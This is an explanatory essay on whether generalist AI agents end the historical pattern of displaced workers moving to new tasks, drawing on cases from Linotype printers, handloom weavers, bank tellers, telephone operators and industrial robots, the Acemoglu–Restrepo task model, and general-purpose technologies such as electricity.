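# Whether generalist AI agents end the pattern of automation moving workers from one task to another

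## How machines have moved workers from one task to another

Automation is the use of machines or programs to do work that people did before. For about two centuries, a new machine usually took over particular tasks, and the people who had done them moved, often with some hardship, to tasks that machines could not yet do. Many economists expect AI to follow the same pattern. Others doubt it, because a single AI system can do many kinds of work and might learn the tasks that displaced workers would otherwise move to.

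Newspaper printers changed tasks as typesetting machines changed. Compositors had set type letter by letter, but from 1886 the Linotype let an operator at a keyboard cast a whole line of type from molten metal, according to the Library of Congress' *The Linotype* (2022). In 1974 the Los Angeles Times replaced hot metal with photographic and electronic typesetting. Its remaining Linotype operators, men with at least 22 years of seniority, moved to proofreading, according to Fleischman's *The L.A. Times* (1977). Company policy was that no permanent employee would lose a job to automation, but the policy did not cover part-timers, and the paper let many of them go, some after eight years. One foreman, Herb Mann, took on a task that had not existed before, writing "formats", the typographic rules that let editors set type by computer without knowing the printer's trade.

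A few years earlier, Mann had told students on a Linotype course that the machine would soon be extinct and that they should instead learn paste-up, which meant fixing printed columns onto a page by hand. The Linotype did disappear, but by 1977 newspapers were turning to pagination, in which a computer lays out the whole page, and paste-up was becoming obsolete too. It lasted longest at papers like the San Francisco Chronicle, which eventually replaced it with an $8 million pagination system, according to CreativePro's *Heavy Metal Madness*.

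### The pattern in four steps

Without the printers' details, the pattern looks like this:

1. A machine takes over some tasks, and people keep the rest.
2. Output gets cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend what they save on something else.
3. Displaced workers move to neighbouring work, meaning tasks or occupations whose skills are close enough to their own.
4. New tasks appear that machines cannot yet do.

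Bank tellers are the clearest example of rising demand protecting jobs for a time. Cash machines spread through the United States in the 1980s and cut the number of tellers each branch needed. They also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and total teller employment stayed broadly stable from 1980 to 2010 (Fortune, 2026). Since 2010 it has fallen by nearly 30 percent, which the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* attributes to digital banking, mobile apps and automation.

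The extra demand needed to maintain employment depends on how much of the job the machine does. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, the other 10 percent "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). A worker who spends a tenth of the time on each piece of work can produce ten times as much, so employment holds only if customers want ten times the output. If they want five times as much, half the jobs disappear. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, farm productivity grew faster than demand for food and farm employment collapsed, as Tawil (2026) points out in *The AI Labor Debate*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Demand may grow enough in health care, education and software,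 since people seem to want far more of all of them than they can now afford. Legal services are harder to predict, because it is unclear whether companies would sue each other twice as often at half the price.

At the Los Angeles Times, workers with seniority moved smoothly into related work, while part-timers had to look for it elsewhere. The transition was smooth partly because the paper had prepared by shrinking its composing room, where it almost stopped hiring full-time staff in the early 1960s. Fleischman also describes a longtime employee who set the horse-racing charts and asked Mann what would happen to him once a machine could do it. Mann bet that he would be retired by then, and the man did retire about two years before the machine could do his job. Much of what looks like workers adapting is older workers leaving and younger ones never being hired.

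New tasks have been plentiful over the long run. Tawil cites an estimate that six in ten of the jobs Americans held in 2018 were in occupations that had emerged since 1940. The estimate doesn't show that the people who lost their old work were the ones who moved into these occupations.

### Narrow machines and generalist agents

A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, such as reading a page of proofs. A job is a set of tasks. Machines have mostly taken over individual tasks rather than whole jobs, leaving employers to decide whether the remaining tasks still made a job.

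Narrow automation is a machine or program built for one task or a few. Engineers must redesign it before it can do others. The Linotype, for example, cast lines of type well but could not check their spelling. A generalist agent is one AI system that carries out many kinds of work from instructions, on a computer or through a robot, without being rebuilt for each one. Robusto (2025), in *The Technologist-Economist Disconnect*, a report for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses "plasticity" to mean how adaptable a technology is after its introduction and how much effort each new use takes. Steam engines and spinning machines had little plasticity. The internet had more, though adapting it took a great deal of human engineering. AI developers can retrain a model for a new use, and sometimes a user only has to describe the new task.

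The contrast is clearer in an office than in a workshop. The economist Jason Furman once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, whose staff of about 35 ranged from recent graduates to senior academics. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did in his time. A machine like the Linotype could not have had that effect, because the council's work was a mixture of tasks, not a single task that could be automated. Furman's estimate is a judgement based on almost no data, and many of his former colleagues reacted badly to an earlier version of it. He also separates reproducing what the council did from working out what it should do next, which he considers the more important question.

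An AI system may be able to do a task without anybody losing work as a result. Researchers use the word exposure for the share of an occupation's or firm's tasks that AI could affect. One well-known study found that GPT-4, together with the software likely to be built around it, could speed up more than half the tasks of over 46 percent of workers. Tawil reads such figures as an upper bound on automation. That seems right for GPT-4, but it dates from 2023 and later systems can do much more. A faster task may also lead to either a layoff or higher pay, and the exposure score is the same in both cases. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, treat exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and the change in employment as separate stages. A firm that already has a capable system still has to work out whether the system is cheaper than an employee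 after including the costs of errors, legal compliance and damage to the firm's reputation.

### The task model

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo turned the four steps into a model in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). The model treats production as a list of tasks, each of which goes to people or machines, depending on which can do it at lower cost. Automation moves tasks from people to machines. Innovation can also create new tasks for people. These changes affect the demand for labour in three ways. By demand for labour, Acemoglu and Restrepo mean the total that employers want to spend on wages, which can rise through more jobs or better pay.

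The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks that people did. The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand for labour when new tasks appear that people do better or more cheaply than machines. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for labour when automation lowers costs and people buy more, including work still done by people. In its simplest form:

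change in labour demand = productivity effect − displacement effect + reinstatement effect

Cost in this model includes the other work a person or machine could be doing, which is the idea behind comparative advantage. A person or machine has a comparative advantage in a task when it gives up less other work to do it than another would, even if the other could do the task better. In an invented example from the newspaper, a foreman can proofread twelve pages in an hour or write four formats, while an operator can proofread eight pages or write one format. The foreman is better at both. But the paper gives up a third of a format for every page he reads, and only an eighth of a format when the operator reads it, so the operator should read the proofs. By the same reasoning, people could still have work alongside an AI system that is better than them at everything, as long as the system's time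 is scarce, though this does not guarantee any minimum pay for that work.

A second invented example shows how the formula works. Suppose an economy has 100 equal tasks, all done by people, and each uses one unit of labour. Machines take over 10 tasks, and people do six new ones. Before any change in demand, people have 100 − 10 + 6 = 96 units of work. If lower prices then lead customers to buy 5 percent more of everything, the 96 tasks use 100.8 units of labour, and workers as a group have slightly more work than before. In the formula, the productivity effect is 4.8, displacement is 10 and reinstatement is 6, for a gain of 0.8. If customers buy only 2 percent more, labour demand falls to 97.9 units. Customers would have to buy about 4.2 percent more to keep it at 100.

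A mediocre machine can therefore be worse for workers than a brilliant one. A machine that is barely cheaper than the people it replaces displaces just as many of them but saves almost no money for anyone to spend. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that automation may reduce wages and employment when the productivity gain is small. They also argue that if automation had been the only change, people would have been confined to a shrinking set of tasks and received a steadily falling share of national income. They credit new tasks with preventing this, but they estimate that displacement sped up and reinstatement weakened over the three decades before they wrote.

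The effect on workers as a group hides differences among them, since the people who lost the 10 tasks may not get the 6 new ones. A later version of the model, which Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) set out in *Tasks at work*, divides workers into groups with different skills and follows what happens when one group loses tasks. Its wages fall relative to everyone else's. Employers then give that group some tasks that other groups used to do, which lowers those groups' wages in turn, and the effect spreads outward to further groups. Because of these "ripple effects", even when displaced workers succeed in moving to neighbouring work, some of the wage loss falls on people whose own tasks no machine has touched.

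In the later model, a technology that "augments" workers can also lower their wages, although people often say that such technology must be good for them. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a better drill, which makes a worker more productive only at drilling. If customers don't want many more holes, fewer hours of drilling are needed, and the driller's real wage can fall. New tasks, by contrast, always raise the wages of the workers who get them in the model, and they raise labour's share of income.

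### What "ending the pattern" could mean

The claim that generalist agents will end the movement of workers from old tasks to new ones could mean any of three different things, and much of the public debate switches between them.

An end to this pattern could mean that displaced workers still find work in related occupations but take longer to find it, perhaps because AI is changing several of those occupations at once. Evidence for this would be that people who lost jobs to AI stayed out of work longer than similar people who lost jobs for other reasons.

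Automation could lower wages in the work that displaced workers move to. The unemployment rate is nearly useless as evidence of this, because everybody can end up with a job while pay falls across a whole set of occupations. A researcher would have to compare pay before and after the move, both for the displaced workers and for the people they now compete with.

The end of this pattern could also mean that there is no paid work left for workers to move to. This version of the claim needs the most evidence. Employment would have to shrink across the economy and stay down, with new tasks going straight to machines. Even very large layoffs of customer-service staff, for example, would not establish it if those people later found other work. A healthy job market today is evidence that this version has not arrived, but we can learn very little from it about whether laid-off workers are taking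 pay cuts.

The labour economist Guy Berger distinguishes these possibilities more clearly than most. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026), he is reasonably confident that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment, which he defines as unemployment at least as bad as in 2009 to 2013 and lasting longer. He is also reasonably confident that AI will often bring declining wages and costly transitions for the workers it affects. Quoted alone, the first claim could make him sound like an optimist and the second like a pessimist. The economist Anton Korinek, by contrast, is describing the last possibility when he writes that labour itself might become "optional for the economy" if the quest for artificial general intelligence succeeds.

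### Who expects what

The case that generalist agents end the pattern starts with the limits of earlier machines. A Linotype operator could become a proofreader because no Linotype could proofread. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, as Tawil summarizes it, Amodei argues that earlier technologies improved over decades, affected particular sectors and left clear roles for people, such as loading and running the machines. AI, he argues, has improved within a few years, threatens junior workers in many fields, and is quickly losing its remaining weaknesses. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, highlights a further step in the argument, that the new jobs that would normally emerge are also cognitive work that AI is well placed to do. Robusto draws the same conclusion about reinstatement, arguing that if AI can learn the tasks that its own existence creates, forecasts that count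 on new occupations to offset job losses are too high.

If machines in the invented economy of 100 tasks can do four of the six new tasks as soon as those tasks appear, people keep 92 tasks. Customers must then buy 8.7 percent more for workers to break even, about double the earlier figure, even though nothing about the original 10 tasks has changed.

The usual reply is that people will move to work where customers want a human being. Amodei doubts there is enough of this work. In a passage quoted in CXM's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Discusses Customer Service Among AI Risks*, he grants that a human touch matters for some tasks but is unsure how many, and adds that "we're talking about finding work for nearly everyone in the labor market".

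The case that the pattern holds starts from the fact that a job is a bundle of tasks. AI may take over many of those tasks "but perhaps not the jobs themselves", according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026). When most of a job becomes cheap, the part that only a person can do limits how much gets done, and employers will pay for it. Optimists expect people to spend much of the savings on construction, hospitality, therapy and other work that is physical or depends on human company. The predicted collapse has not come, and Smith (2026) argues in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* that human labour is "alive and well in the age of AI". Berger asks those who predict both explosive growth and mass unemployment what all the extra output would be for.

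Demand for output becomes demand for labour only if people can produce what customers want next more cheaply than machines can. With narrow machines this was usually a safe assumption, because a machine built for one task was no use for the next. A generalist agent might be able to do the next task too, so the case that people are cheaper has to be made task by task.

Tawil sorts the main participants by when they expect AI to do many work tasks reliably and how strong they expect the forces creating new jobs to be.

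| Group | When AI does many tasks reliably | Job creation | People in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | Within 5 to 10 years | Weak | Dario Amodei, Anton Korinek, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI |
| Patient | After more than 10 years | Moderate | Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, economist Daron Acemoglu |
| Excited | Views vary | Strong | Investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, economist David Autor |

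The patient group argues that AI systems learn less well than people on the job and fail unpredictably, and that companies take years to reorganise around them. Its members can accept that AI will eventually displace many workers while denying that this will happen fast enough to overwhelm the usual adjustments. The excited group holds two different views. Andreessen claims that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will". Autor thinks AI could restore middle-class work if firms and governments use it well, but he explicitly calls this a possibility, not a forecast.

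This classification is useful but has two problems. It treats capability and adoption as one question, though someone could believe that AI will be able to do most office work by 2028 and that firms will take until 2045 to let it. People's views also change. Tawil lists Amodei among the alarmed in April 2026, but a month later Amodei was making the argument about the expanding 10 percent. He qualified it almost at once, saying that AI is moving faster than all earlier technologies, which could bring "big disruption". Lichtenberg takes this speed to be what would stop the optimistic mechanism from working, since markets need time to find new demand and workers need time to retrain.

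The bigger omission is step three, because both questions concern the total amount of work and not whether a particular displaced person can get it. Two people could agree on every cell of the table and still disagree about whether a laid-off paralegal would get one of the new jobs, a worse job, or no job.

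## Where displaced workers went, from handloom weavers to industrial robots

Economists can usually count the people in an occupation before and after a machine arrives, but finding out what happened to those who left is much harder because researchers have to trace them individually. The records are good enough to test whether automation moved workers from one task to another for British handloom weavers, American bank tellers and telephone operators, and workers in the parts of the United States that installed the most industrial robots. Of these groups, researchers have followed the same people over a decade only for the telephone operators.

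### Handloom weavers

Making cotton cloth takes two main steps, spinning raw cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn into fabric, and machines took over the spinning first. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s but only 300 by about 1795, according to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). The spinning machines could not weave, so yarn was suddenly cheap and plentiful, and there were too few people to turn it into cloth. Weaving was easy to learn and families could do it at home, so thousands took it up, including many former spinners. In the best years, from about 1780 to 1800, weavers reportedly worked four days a week and earned 40 shillings. Workers had rioted against spinning machines in 1779 but did not do so again. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond attributed this to the growth of trade, which soon created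 work for anyone the machines displaced.

The power loom arrived about a generation later and did the weaving itself. In the first decade of the 1800s it was hardly faster than a handloom. By the mid-1820s it was up to seven and a half times as fast, and one boy minding two looms could make up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver at home. Factories still needed people to tend and repair the looms, but not many. In 1820 they employed about 11,000 weavers, while about 240,000 people still wove by hand.

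Average weekly pay for handloom weavers fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. Factory workers' pay stayed at around 120 pence, so weavers went from earning twice as much as factory workers to earning less. A parliamentary committee later calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's earnings would buy. On average across the four foods, this amount fell by nearly two-thirds between 1797–1804 and 1818–1825. Weavers had reason to exaggerate because they were petitioning for help, but observers with no sympathy for them described the same decline.

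Most handloom weavers stayed in the trade, and there were still between 200,000 and 250,000 of them in the early 1830s. The historian David Landes thought they were too stubborn to give up their independence for better-paid work under factory discipline, and E. P. Thompson wrote that a man who entered the mill fell in status to a servant or a "hand". Acemoglu and Johnson accept some of this but put more weight on the lack of other work. Machines already did much of the spinning, no other industry nearby was booming, and the cotton factories grew too slowly before the 1820s to take many weavers. The factories also preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control.

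The power loom is unlikely to explain the whole collapse in handloom weavers' pay. Pay had already fallen by more than half by 1820, when Britain had only about 14,000 power looms. If each was then three times as fast as a hand weaver, together they could have done the work of about 42,000 people, in a trade of 240,000. Over the same period, the trade grew by about 56,000 weavers. Anybody could enter weaving, which made it a good refuge for spinners but also let it become overcrowded. This overcrowding probably explains part of the early fall in pay.

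The weavers' decline may have changed the mind of David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics. In 1817 he rejected the writer John Barton's argument that machinery could reduce the demand for labour, and in 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce it. He relied largely on the experience of the spinners, who had been able to move into weaving. In 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* warning that machinery could "render the population redundant, and deteriorate the condition of the labourer" (quoted in Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*). In a letter that year he went further, writing that if machinery could do all the work that labour then did, "there would be no demand for labor".

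Acemoglu and Johnson think events changed David Ricardo's mind about machinery, since he had already heard Barton's argument. He entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on its committee on poor relief while weavers were protesting about their pay. But no document records the moment he changed his mind, and the economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues interpret his new chapter on machinery to mean that he still expected demand for labour to rise in the long run.

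Average real wages across the British economy rose in the long run, but they were roughly flat until the 1830s, when railways began to create new tasks. New tasks became widespread only after about 1850, when somebody who took up weaving at 20 in 1800 would have been 70. Britain had no mass unemployment during these decades, even while the handloom weavers' pay collapsed.

### Cheaper cloth and cheaper bank branches

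Bessen (2015), an economist who studies technology and work, tells a much happier story about the same machine. Over the nineteenth century, power looms removed 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weaving jobs rose. The reason was elastic demand, meaning that a fall in price raised sales by more than enough to make up for it. The number of weavers an industry needs is simply

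labour needed = labour per yard × yards sold

Suppose labour is the only cost, so halving the labour in a yard of cloth also halves its price. If the elasticity of demand is a constant 1.5, sales rise by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, and the industry needs 1.4 times as much labour. If the elasticity is 0.5, sales rise by a factor of only 1.4 and the industry needs 0.7 times as much. Employment rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below.

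When weaving a given amount of cloth takes 98 percent less labour, sales have to grow fifty-fold to employ the same number of weavers. Cotton came closer to that growth than almost any other product could have, because people owned few clothes and wanted more. British imports of raw cotton, a rough guide to how much cloth the country made, grew more than elevenfold between the early 1790s and the early 1830s. Rising exports and population account for some of that increase, so falling prices were not the only cause.

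Bessen's findings and those of Acemoglu and Johnson can both be right because the researchers count different people. Bessen counts jobs in weaving factories. There were almost none of these at first, and many of the people who got them had never been handloom weavers. The researchers also disagree about why factory pay took decades to rise. Bessen thinks wages stagnated until employers and schools had standardised the skills the new machines needed, and then rose sharply. Acemoglu and Johnson blame the shortage of new tasks and the weakness of workers who could neither vote nor legally bargain together.

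Cash machines are Bessen's modern example. They dispensed cash and took deposits, so banks moved tellers towards work the machines could not do, such as advising small businesses and selling loans. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. On these figures, urban teller jobs fell by about 7 percent (13/20 × 1.43 = 0.93). Branches would have had to increase by 54 percent to keep the number of jobs level. Elastic demand therefore saved most, but not all, of the urban teller jobs that cash machines threatened.

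Mobile banking then reduced teller employment, which cash machines had not done. Fortune describes it as automating the whole trip to the bank, and the share of customers who used branches as their main way of banking fell from 36 percent in 2007 to 9 percent in 2025. Banks no longer had much reason to open branches, even if they could run them more cheaply. The University of Michigan's Ford School puts teller employment at about 600,000 in 2010, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 339,200 in 2025, which would be a fall of more than 40 percent. The Burning Glass Institute puts the fall at nearly 30 percent. The estimates probably differ because their starting points come from different surveys.

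The bureau expects another 44,700 teller jobs to disappear by 2035, or about 4,500 a year. It also expects about 26,800 openings a year, all to replace tellers who retire or move to other work. Banks could shrink the occupation without dismissing anybody, much as the Los Angeles Times shrank its composing room. The Burning Glass Institute finds that job postings for tellers have already dropped by almost two-thirds since 2010.

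None of these figures tracks individual tellers, but the bureau's list of similar occupations gives some idea of their options. Median pay for tellers was $43,030 in 2025. Customer service representatives earned slightly more, at $44,770, while receptionists earned $38,010 and cashiers $32,880. Loan officers earned $76,690, and banks had hired more of them as branches expanded. But the job typically requires a bachelor's degree, which a teller's job does not, and this put it out of reach for many tellers.

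### Telephone operators

In 1920 telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, until mechanical switching let callers dial local numbers themselves. Operators still handled long-distance calls, emergencies and requests for information, but AT&T expected to need up to 80 percent fewer of them in large cities. The change to mechanical switching, called a cutover, took a few minutes.

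Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used the fact that similar cities switched to dial telephones at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, switched in March 1939. They found the dates of these cutovers in AT&T's archives and in thousands of newspaper articles, then compared census results for 261 smaller cities that had a cutover before 1940 with those for more than 2,500 that did not. After a cutover, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent.

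Tracing the operators themselves was harder because most women changed their surnames when they married. The researchers used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where descendants had already matched many of the women to their later census records. They followed about 27,000 operators for ten years, roughly half from 1920 and half from 1930, and compared them with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

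Operators whose city had a cutover were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators a decade later, a drop of roughly a third. Those over 25 were also about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Women who still worked were in occupations that paid, on average, about 5 percent less than the ones they would have had without the cutover, and they were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. These pay figures are based on typical earnings in each occupation, because the census did not record individual wages until 1940, so they don't include pay cuts for women who stayed in the same kind of job.

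Switchboards in offices, hotels and hospitals, together with other jobs at the telephone company, absorbed only a small share of the displaced telephone operators. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later and 33 had jobs elsewhere, including ten in shops, eight in clerical work and seven on private switchboards. The other 27 were in neither group. Many of those who found work had first spent time unemployed, and they often earned less.

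Younger women who had not yet started work did much better. In cities with a cutover, the share of women aged 16 to 25 with jobs did not measurably change. For every 100 young women with jobs, there were about 1.5 fewer operators, 0.8 more restaurant workers and 0.5 more typists and secretaries. The youngest more often took restaurant jobs, which paid less, while women in their early twenties more often got office work at similar pay. These results cover white, American-born women, because AT&T hired almost no one else as operators.

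The employment finding is less precise than it sounds. At the 10 percent significance level, the study cannot quite rule out that every lost operator job meant one fewer young woman in work. It found no sign of a general fall in wages, but it cannot rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction.

Dialling had almost no productivity effect that could create jobs elsewhere, because telephone companies often raised their rates after a cutover and a business saved less than an hour and a half a year for each telephone. Any recovery in employment therefore did not come from cheaper telephone service. Feigenbaum and Gross found that most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor who had wanted someone to take patient notes, for example, might now be able to hire a young woman whom the telephone company would otherwise have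 hired. This looks like the reinstatement effect, and it means that even a machine that saves little need not leave workers worse off as a group.

Employment did fall after cutovers in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, and young women also did worse in manufacturing cities, where most of the jobs went to men. Operators had been only about 2 percent of the female workforce, so offices and restaurants could absorb the shock more easily than one that reached many occupations at once.

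### Industrial robots

An industrial robot welds, paints, assembles or moves parts, usually in one place in a factory. It cannot nurse a patient or cook a meal, so displaced factory workers should have had plenty of other tasks to move to. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo tested whether they moved to such tasks by comparing local labour markets across the United States between 1990 and 2007. They used each area's mix of industries to estimate how many robots it had probably received. To avoid confusing the effects of robots with those of local booms and slumps, they based the estimates on how quickly the same industries had adopted robots in Europe.

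One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) cites these results as the first causal estimates for American local labour markets. In a hypothetical area with 100,000 adults, 60,000 of whom have jobs, sixty extra robots would leave about 200 fewer people in work, or more than three for each robot. The national effect was still small because there were few robots.

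These estimates already account for some of the benefit other areas get from cheaper goods, and the effects within an affected area were larger. They are the clearest evidence against assuming that narrow machines always leave enough work nearby. But the study measures employment rates by area and doesn't track individuals, so a welder who retired early lowers the rate as much as a school-leaver who never found a first job.

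Results from other countries vary on whether total employment falls and on which workers lose. A study by the economist Anders Humlum, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, found that robots mainly harmed older displaced workers, which fits what happened to the telephone operators.

### Adding up displacement and new work

Case studies may be unrepresentative because historians tend to write about the most dramatic cases. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* estimates yearly displacement and reinstatement across the whole US economy.

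| Effect on labour demand, per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |

In the first period the two almost cancelled out, so labour demand could grow about as fast as productivity. In the second, the gap of 0.35 percent a year would on its own have lowered labour demand by about 10 percent over the thirty years. Productivity growth might have offset this, but it was also slower.

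Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred these numbers from changes in the share of each industry's income that went to workers, rather than by counting tasks. They removed the part of each change that wages and the cost of capital could explain, and attributed the remainder to a change in the tasks that people did. They called a negative remainder over a five-year window displacement and a positive one reinstatement.

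The remainder includes everything the calculation left out. Labour's share can fall without any new machine if companies gain the power to charge higher prices or move their most labour-intensive work abroad. The method also offsets changes that happen together against each other. An industry that automates ten tasks and creates eight in the same five years is recorded as having displaced two and created none, so both true rates could be higher than those in the table. The slowdown in reinstatement is plausible, but it is inferred from income data and should carry less weight than a count of new work would.

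Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller came closer to such a count in *New Frontiers* (2024). They collected job titles that government lists had added over eight decades and linked them to census records. Montes-Rojas and colleagues note that this research produced the estimate that most people now work in occupations that emerged after 1940. Before 1980, much of the new work was in mid-paid factory and office jobs. Since then, more of it has been in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services, neither of which is an easy move for someone leaving a mid-paid job.

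New job titles don't always mean new tasks. Many describe specialised versions of old jobs, such as "medical stenographer", which appeared in the operators' era for someone who took notes in a doctor's office. The job was new to doctors' offices, but taking notes was an old task. The distinction matters when judging whether a machine can do the new job too, because a machine that already takes notes for lawyers may need little alteration to take them for doctors. It may matter less to a person looking for work, since either kind of new job pays wages.

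### Which part of the job the machine takes

Two people can lose the same number of tasks to computers and see their pay move in opposite directions. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work in 1980, and both looked likely to lose out to computers. By 2018, accounting clerks' wages had risen 39 percent while their numbers had fallen 32 percent. Inventory clerks' wages had fallen 13 percent and their numbers had grown 175 percent. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, attribute the difference to how much expertise the automated tasks had required.

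Accounting software took over filing and simple arithmetic, the easy part of an accounting clerk's job, and left clerks to reconcile difficult accounts and solve problems. Fewer people were qualified to do that work, so pay rose. Scanners and software took over the hard part of an inventory clerk's job, tracking and pricing stock, and left counting and shelving. Many more people could do that work, and competition among them held down pay.

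Autor and Thompson studied 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured the expertise a task required by the words in its description, assuming that more specialised work is described in rarer words. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, a large but not extreme change, its wages rose by 18 percent and its employment tended to fall. Losing tasks had a separate effect, tending to reduce both jobs and pay, as the usual account of automation would predict.

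Vocabulary is a rough measure of expertise, since some occupations have more jargon than others. These averages are also weak evidence that workers benefited. When an occupation becomes harder to enter, the least expert people leave, and the average wage rises even if nobody who stays gets a raise. The 39 percent figure excludes, for example, an accounting clerk who lost her job in 1995.

The theory does make sense of the power loom, which took over the skilled part of weaving and left machine-minding that factories could give to children. It also allows for automation to lower the skill a job requires at first and raise it later. Amazon's inventory systems first made warehouse work simpler and open to more people. Now that robots are taking over the simple physical work, the remaining warehouse jobs may become more technical, better paid and scarcer, and people who qualified for the simpler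 work may lack the expertise to do them.

### Who recovered

Young people could adjust by choosing a different first job. A 16-year-old in Lowell in 1939 lost one of several possible careers, while a 35-year-old operator had a skill that was little use outside the telephone company. Later generations of young women found work, and the weavers' grandchildren eventually did too. The displaced workers themselves were more likely to be out of work or paid less. The robot study also gives reason to doubt that even the wider local economy always recovers within a couple of decades.

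New work tended to go to people other than those who had been displaced. As Autor and Thompson observe, displaced factory workers rarely became computer programmers. Displaced workers who did move successfully usually could because a neighbouring trade was growing, did not require long training, and could not be done by the machine that had taken their old work. The spinners who took up weaving had all of these advantages. Spinning machines around 1780 could not weave cloth, so the spinners they displaced had about twenty good years at the loom.

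## What happened to workers under steam, electricity and computers

Steam, electricity and computers each had far more uses than a spinning machine and spread across most of the economy, and people still had work afterwards. Anyone who expects AI to stop workers from moving from old tasks to new ones has to explain why none of these three technologies did.

### General-purpose technologies

Economists call steam, electricity and computers general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the usual definition in 1995. Jovanovic and Rousseau, who compare the eras of electricity and computing, restate it as three features. A general-purpose technology spreads to most sectors, keeps getting better and cheaper, and makes it easier to invent other things. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) contrasts steam power with a better bread oven, which lacks the first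 feature because it helps only bakers.

Steam engines powered factories and railways and, after decades of improvement, reached farms. Farmers threshed grain by hand or with horses until the 1860s, when steam engines on wheels made threshing more than a hundred times as productive, according to *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024).

Electricity became much cheaper for manufacturers as large power stations replaced generators in individual factories, and it led to new machines and new kinds of factory. Its benefits were unusually widespread. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) found that productivity growth sped up during the 1920s in 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries. The exception was transport equipment, where productivity had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade.

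Computers and other office machines provided less than 2 percent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and about 18 percent in 1992. They became steadily cheaper relative to what they could do, and they created new kinds of work such as desktop publishing.

AI fits this definition too, but the definition doesn't cover who does the work, so two technologies can both meet it and have very different effects on workers. David and Wright also complain that economists have listed so many technologies, including lasers and mass production, that the concept "may be getting out of hand".

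### A general input and a general worker

Electricity could power many kinds of work, but somebody had to design a machine for each, such as a loom, a pump or a printing press. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg similarly described most general-purpose technologies as "enabling technologies" that open up opportunities "rather than offering complete, final solutions". A generalist agent is more like a general worker, because a person can describe a task and the agent can attempt it.

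A general input such as electricity leaves people plenty to do. People had to design and build each electrical machine, wire the factory, load and tend the machine, and repair it when it broke. Some of this work, such as electrical engineering, was new. They also kept every task for which nobody had yet built a machine.

It also spreads displacement over a long time, because every use is a separate engineering project. Inventors had steam-powered machines in the early 1800s, but farmers waited until the 1860s for a steam engine they could thresh with, and took another half-century to adopt it widely. Petrol tractors later completed the mechanization of farming. Farming's share of American employment fell from more than 40 percent in 1880 to about 3 percent in 1970, or roughly 4 percentage points a decade. At that pace, much of the decline could come from farmers' children choosing other work.

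### Forty-five years to electrify the factory

Economic historian Paul David's 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer" made factory electrification the standard example of the delay between a new technology's arrival and its effect on productivity. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet an observer in 1900 would have seen little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network's summary of David's argument.

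A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned a long shaft. Belts and gears carried its power to hammers, presses and looms, sometimes through a hole in the ceiling to the floor above. Somebody had to keep the coal fire going even to run a single machine, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Managers had to place machines where the shaft could reach them, regardless of the order of the work.

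American manufacturers replaced this system in three stages between about 1880 and 1930. First they swapped the steam engine for a large electric motor and kept the long shafts. Then they divided the machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. Finally they gave every machine a motor and got rid of the shafts. Devine reconstructed these stages from the engineering journals of the time in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*.

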